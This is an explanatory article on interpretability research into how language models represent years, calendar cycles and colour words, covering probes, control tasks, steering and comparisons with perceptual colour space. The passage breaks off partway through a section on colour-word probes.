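# How large language models encode colours, years and calendar dates, and whether this shows a world model

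## How concepts are looked for inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Training adjusts its parameters, over billions or trillions of words, until the predictions are good. The model's output usually agrees with facts that nobody programmed into it, such as that Wednesday follows Tuesday, that 1969 came before 1984, and that crimson looks more like scarlet than like teal. Since about 2021, researchers have found that the numbers the model computes to produce its output often agree with such facts too. In these numbers, years lie along a line or a curve, months and weekdays form a ring, and colour words keep some of the arrangement that colours have in human vision.

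People disagree about what these patterns show. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) sets out two hypotheses. A model may have learned only an enormous collection of correlations between words, or, because it has to compress so much text, it may have learned a compact model of whatever produced the text. The second is usually called a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors the relations among things in the world and that the system uses to produce its answers, though some philosophers require more than this and others less. Researchers look inside the model because its answers alone cannot settle which hypothesis is right. Wednesday follows Tuesday so often in text that a system with only a table of word sequences would get the order right, and so would a system with an internal calendar.

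Colours, years and calendar units suit this purpose because their true structure is known, so it can be compared with a model's version, which isn't possible for a concept like justice. Colours can be placed in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose axes are lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow, and in which distance approximates the difference people see. Years form a line, while weekdays and months form cycles of seven and twelve. A method that turned everything into a straight line would do well on years but fail on months, so comparing the cases also helps check the method. Colour is also useful for a reason given in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). If a model trained only on text reproduces the colour space, then ordinary text must carry that structure, and next-word training, or something close to it,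 must be enough to extract it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model works on tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. "Tuesday" is usually one token; a four-digit year may be one or several, depending on the model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token first gets a vector, that is, a list of numbers, from a fixed table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both read the token's current vector through a matrix and add their result back to it:

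$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The running total $x$ is the token's *residual stream*. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token. An *activation* is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. In most of the experiments on years and weekdays, it is the residual stream at that layer. In the Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied, this list has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries. They recorded it at the last token of a name, where the attention heads could already have added information from the rest of the name.

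To find a concept such as the year, researchers look for a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of all the entries in the residual stream. There is no reason to expect a single entry to represent the year. Every component reads the residual stream through a matrix, so one could rotate the whole space and rotate the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

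### The linear probe

The standard way to find such a direction is a *linear probe*, a linear regression or linear classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. Suppose a researcher has $n$ song titles and the year of each. She runs every title through the model, stacks the activations into a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows, puts the years in a column $Y$, and solves for the weights $W$. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression:

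$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When the label is a single number, $\hat{W}$ is a single direction, and the probe's prediction depends on how far an activation lies along that direction. Training the probe does not change the language model.

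The usual score is *R²*, the share of the variance in the label that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average year scores 0. The score is informative only on held-out data, meaning titles the probe did not see in training. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any seven labels, even arbitrary ones, so a perfect fit to the seven weekdays is not evidence that the model encodes them.

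Held-out sentences do not fully cure this. If "Tuesday" occurs in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can learn to recognise the word and attach the label by rote. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of a probe's success is of this sort. Their probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of 2018. For the *control task* they gave each word in the vocabulary a random one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. Such tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. *Selectivity* is the score on the true labels minus the score on the control task:

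| Probe | True labels | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the true grammatical labels. But the MLP probe learns meaningless labels almost as well as the true ones, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Taking the control into account can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

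Abdou and colleagues applied the idea to colour by randomly swapping the CIELAB codes of their colour samples and subtracting the variance that a probe could still explain. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats this subtraction, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) runs the check with ten shuffles on three trained copies of each model. On a two-way task, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is chance, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

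Selectivity guards against memorising by the probe, but it doesn't address a larger problem, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation but not whether the model uses the information. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations. His review also cites work that found probes can decode a good deal even from networks with randomised weights, so a raw probe score should be compared with that baseline too.

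### Looking without labels

Researchers train a probe using the correct labels, so some of the shape they find with it may come from that training rather than from the language model. Other methods use only the model's activations, without labels.

*Principal components* are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first captures the most variance, the second captures the most of what remains at right angles to the first, and so on. They are computed without labels, so if a researcher plots the activations for the twelve months on two components and sees a ring, the labels did not produce it, although she still chose which two components to plot. Gurnee and Tegmark also use principal components to restrict their probes, training them on only a few of the largest, which cuts the number of weights by a factor of a hundred or more. A clear pattern in the leading components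 can also mislead. Chris Olah warns in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the remaining variance, which is tempting to dismiss as noise, may help the model keep neighbouring values apart.

Principal components describe a chosen set of activations, and they mix together whatever varies within it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a more ambitious tool. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, on the assumption that a model stores far more concepts than its activations have entries but needs only a few at a time. In the form that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give, training minimises, over many activations $x$,

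$$\|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

The matrix $E$ turns the activation into a long list of strengths, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and $D$, whose columns are the dictionary entries, combines the columns according to these strengths to reconstruct the activation. The first term of the training loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second counts the dictionary entries in use. In practice, researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty because they cannot train on a count directly. After training, they look at which texts activate each entry.

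This kind of dictionary represents a ring awkwardly. Two directions would span the ring's plane, but most points would need both at once, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder tends to use many near-parallel directions instead, so Engels and colleagues group dictionary entries that point in similar directions and examine each group as a whole. A dictionary can also be incomplete, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Anthropic's team trained an autoencoder with 13 million features and found entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model, Claude, could also answer questions about individual street intersections.

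### Steering

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation during a run and watch the output. This is *steering*. In its simplest form one adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the residual stream,

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

and lets the remaining layers carry on from there. The vector may come from a probe, from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or from the difference between activations for contrasting inputs, which is how Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, compute it for Llama models. The best-known case is from 2024, when Anthropic researchers turned up a dictionary entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model's replies drifted towards the bridge. A more exact variant replaces only part of an activation with the matching part from another prompt.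 Put Friday's component where Monday's was, and a question about "two days from Monday" should get the answer for Friday, if that component is what the model computes with.

Good probing results do not guarantee good steering results. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point about image models, in which a linear classifier may separate two classes perfectly even though no single direction moves every example from one class to the other.

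### The linear representation hypothesis

All these tools rest on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents features as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input, such as being a French word or mentioning a bridge. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of steering and related methods, treats the hypothesis as their foundation. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

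Cyclic concepts make trouble for it. A single direction assigns each weekday one number. Line the days up from Monday to Sunday, and the two ends, which are one day apart in life, come out six steps apart. Reordering does not help, because a line has ends and a week has none. Two numbers are enough, however. Let $k$ run from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and place each day at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

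On the weekday circle, every day is equally far from both its neighbours. The circle's two coordinates can't be treated as separate features, because the first leaves at most two possible values for the second. Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* when no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together, and they give the weekday circle as an example.

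How serious a problem this is depends on which hypothesis is meant. Olah, in the same Anthropic notes, concedes that his team's earlier wording conflated two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they add up and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle contradicts only the first, because each point on it can still be a direction of its own, with Tuesday at one angle and Wednesday at the next. To test whether the circle is more than seven such directions, Olah suggests checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. A continuous curve, loop or surface of this kind is called a *representation manifold*.

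*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues argue that the strong version, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, while the weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. They want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. Their survey illustrates why with a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified pieces as "black" or "white" with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% with the labels "mine" and "yours", which showed that the network did encode the pieces linearly.

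### A ladder of claims

The phrase "the model represents years" can mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them. In order of ambition:

1. A probe can decode the information from the activations.
2. The arrangement of the activations matches the real thing: a line for years, a ring for months, something like CIELAB for colours.
3. The model uses the information to produce its output.
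4. The model uses the same information consistently across tasks.

Decoding is the easiest to establish, but philosophers have long noticed that it proves little. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) observes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, yet no process in the tree uses them. *Use and usability* (2026) adds that a reliable correlation does not determine what a state is about. An activation that tracks a song's release year will also track its genre and recording technology, and the correlation alone doesn't show which of these the activation is about.

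A probe alone cannot establish matching arrangement. If a model stored the seven weekdays as directions at right angles to one another, with no order among them, a probe trained to output their coordinates on a circle would still succeed perfectly. A matrix can map seven independent directions to any seven points, so the circle would come from the probe rather than the model. Evidence for arrangement therefore has to come from methods that are not trained on the target coordinates, such as principal components, or from a *similarity-structure comparison*, which checks whether pairs that are close in one space are also close in the other.

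Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation, which runs from input to activation, from its *use*, which runs from activation to output. Probes give evidence only about formation, so testing use requires intervening on the activations. A model can use a representation that isn't arranged like the thing it represents. For example, it could answer calendar questions from an unordered lookup table. Changing an entry would then change the answer, even though the activations would not form a ring.

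Consistency across tasks is the most demanding claim, and it comes closest to what people usually mean by a world model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a similar standard for beliefs, with four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. To test consistency for years, researchers could shift a song's activation along the year direction, then ask the model when the song came out, whether it is older than another song, and who was president at the time. If only the first answer changes, the model uses that direction for one kind of question and something else for the others.

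## Linear probes for years and dates

Much of the recent argument about dates inside language models goes back to experiments that Gurnee and Tegmark ran in 2023. They trained ridge-regression probes to predict each name's recorded date from the activation at the name's last token. They used the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and six smaller Pythia models. The names did not include the dates, so the probes had to rely on what the model had learned about each name or on clues in the name itself.

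The three datasets cover famous people, creative works and news headlines. The first contains roughly the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. The titles of songs, films and books include the creator's name ("Stephen King's It"), since many titles are too generic to identify a work. Each creator's works were all in either the training data or the test data, so the probe could not succeed merely by recognising the creator. The headlines come from *New York Times* desks that cover current events. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes placed 60% of the way through the layers.

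| Dataset | Items | Date to predict | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 37,539 | death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films, books | 31,321 | release, 1950 to 2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | publication, 2010 to 2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

R² and the spread of the dates together give a rough error in years. If the works were spread evenly over 1950 to 2020, their standard deviation would be about 20 years, and an R² of 0.885 would leave a typical error of $20\sqrt{1-0.885}$, or about seven years. The historical figures cover three millennia, so their errors are much larger. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probe on Llama-2-7B, got nearly the same R² (0.78), and found a median error of 95 years.

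The last column of the table gives results for a probe with a hidden layer of 256 units, which can fit curves that a linear probe can't. It performs barely better than the linear probe, and on headlines with the 7B model it does worse (0.467 against 0.564), presumably because it overfits. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, though they add, more cautiously, that time is at least linearly decodable.

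Scores rose with model size, and within each model they rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Pythia models scored much lower than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion. Asking for the date, with a prompt such as "What was the release date of", made little or no difference, so the model seems to retrieve the date whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers had expected. Writing names in capitals also lowered them, but by less. Adding a full stop to a headline and probing there was the only change that clearly helped, perhaps because the model summarises the sentence at its closing punctuation.

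The researchers also trained probes on only the largest principal components. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². Rank correlation measures only whether the predictions come in the right order. They took this to mean that the order of dates is prominent in the activations, and that the probe needs its extra weights mainly to convert the model's scale into calendar years. The same gap would probably appear if the model spaced its years unevenly, for instance logarithmically.

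### Timelines built from categories

Gurnee and Tegmark's main worry was that the probe might be supplying the timeline. They explain it with countries on a map, but it applies equally to dates. Suppose a model has one direction $v_d$ for each decade, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, with no order among them. The activation for a song from 1967 contains the 1960s direction and none of the others. The probe can then learn the weights

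$$w = \sum_d m_d\, v_d$$

where $m_d$ is the middle year of decade $d$. For the 1967 song it outputs 1965. The order of the decades comes entirely from the labels that the researcher gave the probe.

Such a probe would score extremely well. An even spread of years over a span of length $L$ has variance $L^2/12$. For a century that is $100^2/12 \approx 833$. Guessing the middle of the right decade leaves an error of $10^2/12 \approx 8.3$, so

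$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{8.3}{833} \approx 0.99$$

With $k$ equal periods, the formula becomes $1 - 1/k^2$. Three periods give 0.89, about what the probe scored on songs, films and books with Llama-2-70B. If the works were evenly spread over time, a model that only sorted them into three eras could therefore have produced that score.

To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed whole blocks from the probe's training data: a century of historical figures, a decade of artworks or a year of headlines. If the model has unordered decade directions, the probe should fail on the missing block, because a probe trained without the 1970s has no data from which to learn the right weight for the 1970s direction. They scored each name by *proximity error*, the share of other names whose predicted dates are closer to its true date than its own predicted date is. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe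 gives 0.

For Llama-2-70B, the error rose only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119 for held-out centuries, from 0.105 to 0.122 for held-out decades of artworks, and from 0.182 to 0.200 for held-out years of headlines. It rose much more for places, from 0.071 to 0.164, when a country was missing from the probe's training data. The results for dates rule out a separate, unrelated category for each century, decade or year, but not categories that cross those boundaries, as Gurnee and Tegmark concede. If a model had a direction for the Cold War, a probe could learn its weight from the 1960s and 1980s and apply it to the 1970s without having seen that decade.

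A probe might also combine separate timelines for songs and books. To test this, the researchers left out one kind of entity at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing kind. The error stayed at 0.149 for historical figures, but rose from 0.144 to 0.219 for headlines and from 0.159 to 0.271 for artworks. The predicted order of the artworks was still good, so much of the added error was probably a constant shift. Songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades, so a probe trained on some kinds can place the others too early or too late. This is evidence that different kinds of artwork share a date direction, but not that one scale fits them all.

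### What word associations can do

Barenholtz used Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B to test whether probes on the historical figures detect only the century of death rather than the date. A predictor given only the century reaches an R² of about 1.00, so a probe can score well just by getting the century right. To check the order within centuries, he subtracted each century's average from the true and predicted dates and correlated the remainders. For Llama-2-7B the correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect order and 0 none. He also removed from the activations everything that a century label could predict. This removed less than 4% of their variance, but a new probe trained on what was left had an R² of 0.01 or less.

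The information about the century could come from associations between words, which static word vectors also capture. A *static word vector* is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, and it is the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. R² was between 0.42 and 0.57, depending on the set of vectors. With vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which gave each person their own vector, R² reached 0.80, against 0.82 for Llama-2-7B on the same people. This comparison somewhat favours the static vectors, because a language model has to work out who is meant from the name, and because the datasets also come from Wikipedia. But it shows that associations between words and people can contain nearly all the date information that this probe finds.

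Barenholtz also used much larger held-out blocks, cutting the figures into five periods with about equal numbers of people. The median errors, in years, for GloVe (a widely used set of static word vectors) and Llama-2-7B were:

| Period missing from training | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
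| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |
| None (random split) | 174 | 101 |

Over all five periods together, R² fell from 0.78 with random splits to 0.19 for Llama-2-7B, and from 0.68 to 0.11 for Pythia-2.8B. Most of the drop comes from the earliest and latest periods, where the probe has to extrapolate. In the middle periods, the Llama-2-7B probe does about as well as with random splits, which agrees with Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that leaving out a single century makes little difference.

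But GloVe, a set of word vectors with no further processing, also does about as well as usual in the middle periods, probably because vocabulary changes gradually and people of the seventeenth century share associations with those of the sixteenth and eighteenth. So success on a held-out century is weaker evidence for an internal timeline than it first appears. The probe also finds little order within the held-out period. Its median error for people who died between 1600 and 1814 is 97 years, while guessing the middle year of that period for everyone would give a median error of about 54.

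Barenholtz left out the artworks and headlines. The largest model he tested was the smallest of the three Llama-2 models, so Llama-2-70B may be better at ordering people within a century than the models he tested.

Spelling is an even simpler source of clues, because names go in and out of fashion. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how well counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the names predict Gurnee and Tegmark's dates, and how much of the gap between this baseline and perfect prediction the language-model probes close. They close at least 75% of it for artworks (songs, films and books). For historical figures they close 58% with the larger model and 46% with the smaller, and for headlines 54% and 21%. So letters alone can't explain the results, least of all for artworks, whose dates Barenholtz did not examine.

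One way to leave the probe less to memorise is not to train one. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, worked with embeddings, the vectors that commercial models return for a whole text. They took a few early texts $p_{\text{early}}$ and a few late ones $p_{\text{late}}$, summed the differences,

$$d = \sum (p_{\text{late}} - p_{\text{early}})$$

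and ranked all the other texts by how closely their embeddings pointed along $d$. For American State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the ranking came out in roughly chronological order. They also used daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, with a control in which they drew the "early" and "late" texts at random. The axis needs only a handful of dated examples, so the researcher has little chance to impose a timeline by fitting thousands of weights. However, a speech of 2003 differs from one of 1993 in its subjects and names, and an axis of changing subjects would also put them in order.

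Dictionary methods give a more detailed picture of what might underlie such an axis. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, using transcoders, which are relatives of the sparse autoencoder trained to approximate an MLP layer with a large dictionary of directions. Layers 4 to 7 have entries for four-digit years and for years starting with 20. Layer 4 also has an entry for the names of contemporary public figures, and layer 7 has one for the language of the coronavirus pandemic. These look more like overlapping markers of a period than positions on a line. That would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that the model represents each event as a mixture of the nearest points in a mesh of reference points at several scales. But even if the model had a continuous timeline, a sparse dictionary would tend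 to break it up, as it does a ring.

### Time neurons

None of the results so far show that a model uses its date direction. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs of use in single neurons, the hidden units of an MLP. Each neuron reads from the residual stream with one list of weights and writes to it with another. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Projecting the activations onto these weights gave values that tracked the true dates. The model learned these weights without the probe's labels, so the labels can't explain the result, although the researchers did use the probe to find the neurons.

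The best example of a single neuron that tracks dates is neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of artworks. Researchers gave the model sentences of the form "[title] by [creator] was written in 19" for a famous song, a film and a book, and set the neuron's activation to the same value on every token. When they repeated this with different values, the model's prediction for the decade changed in all three cases. For comparison, they ran the same test on nine other neurons from the layer.

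Gurnee and Tegmark also set time neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for where this most worsened the model's predictions in Wikipedia articles. For neuron 9387 in layer 18, most of the ten worst cases come from passages about pop singles of the early 1990s, where the model failed to predict a title or a name, never a date. For neuron 3610, two of the ten worst cases were digits of a year. The neurons may help the model choose a title that fits the period, or they may respond to pop releases in general. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model has learned temporal features and uses them. The sweep shows that one neuron can influence a date, but it covered only three sentences, and the worst cases in Wikipedia suggest that these neurons affect more than dates.

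### Day, month and year in five languages

The experiments on names test whether a model has retrieved a date that is not in the text. Researchers can also give the model a written date and look at how it arranges the day, month and year. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) did this in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and compared the results with how well the models reason about dates. *The Other Mind* (2025) used a variant that probes for the distance between two years.

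They considered two explanations for mistakes. The first is tokenisation, since a tokeniser may split 2034 into four separate digits, or the Hausa month name Oktoba into three meaningless pieces. They scored this fragmentation from 0 to 1, counting broken components, lost separators, extra tokens and the overall mismatch with a sensible split, with weights fitted to human ratings. The second is how dates are arranged inside the model. They averaged the activations for each year from 1990 to 2024 over several contexts, trained a linear probe to predict the year, and called its R² *temporal linearity*. They did the same for months and days. They tested models from families including Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 3, OLMo and Mistral on 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events.

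In English and Chinese, models with higher temporal linearity answered more questions correctly, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75 across models. The correlation was 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and only 0.10 in Hausa. Fragmentation correlated strongly with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but weakly in English (−0.17). Bhatia and colleagues then fitted a regression to 285,000 individual answers, allowing for the difficulty of each question and the general ability of each model. Linearity was again the stronger predictor in English, German and Chinese (coefficient 0.087), and fragmentation was stronger in Arabic and Hausa (−0.126). They interpret this to mean that a model needs to recover the parts of a date from its tokens before the arrangement of those parts matters.

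Of the three date components, taken separately, the linearity of the year generally predicted accuracy best, most clearly in English and Chinese. The linearity of the month and day correlated with accuracy less strongly and less regularly.

This goes further than a probe score alone because it links how models represent years internally to how accurately they do arithmetic. But the link is only a correlation, as the authors acknowledge, since better training could separately make the representation of years more linear and improve the arithmetic. The probe also has only 35 years to fit, far fewer than its number of weights, so R² depends heavily on which years it was trained on. The low-resource group contains just two languages.

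### Why a line understates a cycle

Bhatia and colleagues take the weaker results for months and days to mean that models represent them less robustly than years. Another possible explanation is that months form a cycle, so a linear probe for month number scores poorly even when their representations lie on a perfect circle.

Number the months from 1 to 12 and place month $k$ at the angle $\theta_k = 2\pi(k-1)/12$, so that its two coordinates are $\cos\theta_k$ and $\sin\theta_k$. A linear probe can only add a constant to a weighted sum of these coordinates. Least squares gives the best choice:

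$$\hat{k} = 6.5 - \cos\theta_k - 3.73\,\sin\theta_k$$

Over the full circle, the cosine and the sine each have variance ½ and are uncorrelated, so the predictions have variance $(1^2 + 3.73^2)/2 \approx 7.46$. The month numbers themselves have variance $(12^2-1)/12 \approx 11.92$. Hence

$$R^2 = \frac{7.46}{11.92} \approx 0.63$$

The individual predictions show what goes wrong. January comes out as 5.5, the same as June. December comes out as 7.5, the same as July, and March and April both get 2.8. The probe looks at the circle from the side, where opposite edges overlap, and it has no way to represent the jump from 12 back to 1. For $n$ evenly spaced items the general formula is

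$$R^2 = \frac{6}{(n^2-1)\,\sin^2(\pi/n)}$$

which gives 0.66 for the seven weekdays and approaches 0.61 as $n$ grows.

A score of about 0.63 for month number could come from a model that arranges the months in a perfect circle. A higher score would not show that the months lie on a line, because real activations have thousands of other dimensions that the probe can use to tell the months apart. Using the cosine and sine of each month's angle as labels removes the jump from December to January and lets the probe score 1 on a perfect circle. However, as with the weekdays, the probe could also succeed if the months had no order.

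### Decoding a date and using it

Even a probe that predicts years perfectly may rely on a direction that isn't specific to years. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) reports experiments with birth years and other numerical properties. Its regression predicts the number the model gives when asked, rather than the true number, so it can reproduce the model's mistakes. Changing an activation along the resulting directions changed the model's answers, but it also had large side effects on other numerical properties. A probe's "birth year" direction may therefore partly encode numerical size in general. In the largest model tested, the intended effect was strong and the side effects were smaller, which suggests that this model also has directions specific to one property.

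A probe also can't show whether a model has a single representation of a date or several. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to find the year a model treats as the present. One is to ask the model what year it is. The other is to check which verb tense it predicts after different years. After "In 1960 there", a model predicts "was", and after a year far in the future it predicts "will". The model's implied present is the year at which "will" becomes more likely than "was". In 13 models that had not yet had any instruction training, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

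For the grammatical task, the researchers trained a direction in OLMo2-7B so that swapping the component along it between two prompts, say one with 1960 and one with 2040, would also swap the tense. A probe, by contrast, would be trained to predict the year. The researchers found such a direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22, but none in a model with random weights. In early layers, the swap also worked with four-digit numbers that weren't dates, so the direction there responds to anything that looks like a year. Because only the tense had to change, the direction may encode only whether a year is in the past, not a full timeline.

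The researchers found no consistent mechanism of this kind for the direct question. Telling the model in its prompt that it was a different year changed the stated year as intended for 94.6% of 351 target years, but moved the grammatical present to the target year for only 1.7%.

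## Colour words inside models compared with perceptual colour space

Specifying a colour takes three numbers, whereas a date takes only one. Colour scientists can estimate how different any two colours look, so researchers can check whether colour words with similar representations inside a model stand for colours that look alike. Unlike a linear probe, this similarity-structure comparison needs no training. The two methods have given very different results on the same colour words.

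### Chips, names and distances

With $L$, $a$ and $b$ for a colour's positions on CIELAB's three axes, the simplest measure of the difference between two colours is the straight-line distance:

$$\Delta E = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

Under controlled conditions, the smallest colour difference people can notice is a distance of about 2.3. Distances are most reliable for colours that look fairly alike. Few people have a firm view on whether yellow is further from navy or from purple, so the order of large distances means less.

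The colours often come from the Munsell chart, whose 330 standard samples, known as chips, cover the range of colours people see. Abdou and colleagues took their data from the *Color Lexicon of American English*, for which 51 people named every chip in one word, using 122 different words in total. Averaging the CIELAB positions of all the chips that people called "olive" gives a position for that word.

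### Eighteen words in three models

Abdou and colleagues studied the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which date from 2018 to 2020. These models are trained to fill in hidden words or spot replaced ones, rather than to predict the next word. For the similarity comparison, the researchers kept the 18 colour words that people had used at least 100 times, including "red", "green", "maroon", "lavender" and "aqua". They put each word into three sentence frames ("the … is red", "I have a red …", "the red … is there") with 122 nouns for things that come in many colours, such as skirts and fans. They then averaged the activations over these sentences to get one vector per word at each layer.

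Eighteen colour words make 153 pairs. The researchers computed the similarity of each pair in the model and in CIELAB, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. This measure is based on comparing two pairs at a time. The rankings agree if they put the same pair first, for example if both place red and maroon as more alike than olive and aqua. τ is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, so 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 is the level expected by chance.

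In the best layer, τ was 0.24 for BERT and 0.23 for ELECTRA. A τ of 0.24 means the two rankings agree in 62% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The match is weak but unlikely to be an accident, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the CIELAB positions. The agreement is also coarse. Violet is close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the order within such clusters does not consistently match. According to *Color Me Correctly* (2025), the eleven basic colour words also cluster by hue in text embeddings.

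The researchers also trained a linear map from the vectors to the chips' CIELAB coordinates and scored it by selectivity, with shuffled coordinates as the control task. Their baselines were fastText static word vectors and co-occurrence statistics computed from the words within one, two or three places of each colour word. The table gives results for the best layer of each language model, using the sentence frames.

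| Source of the word vectors | Similarity comparison (τ) | Linear map (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence, one word away | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence, up to two words | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Co-occurrence, up to three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT-mini (4 layers) | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| BERT-large | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.23 | 0.78 |

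Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space markedly better than simple word statistics do. In the similarity comparison, that holds against raw co-occurrence counts but hardly against fastText, which BERT-large beats by 0.01, and only in its best layer. Averaged over all layers, BERT-large scores 0.19 and ELECTRA-large 0.16, both below fastText. Simple statistics about which words appear near which colours already contain most of the colour structure that these models show.

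### How people's naming gets into the linear map

The scores for the linear map are high and vary little, from 0.70 for counts of neighbouring words to 0.78 for ELECTRA. Part of the reason is probably the way the researchers built the chip vectors. A chip has no vector in a language model, so they averaged the vectors of the words that people had used for it. If 30 people called a chip "green" and 21 called it "turquoise", its vector was

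$$\frac{30\,v_{\text{green}} + 21\,v_{\text{turquoise}}}{51}$$

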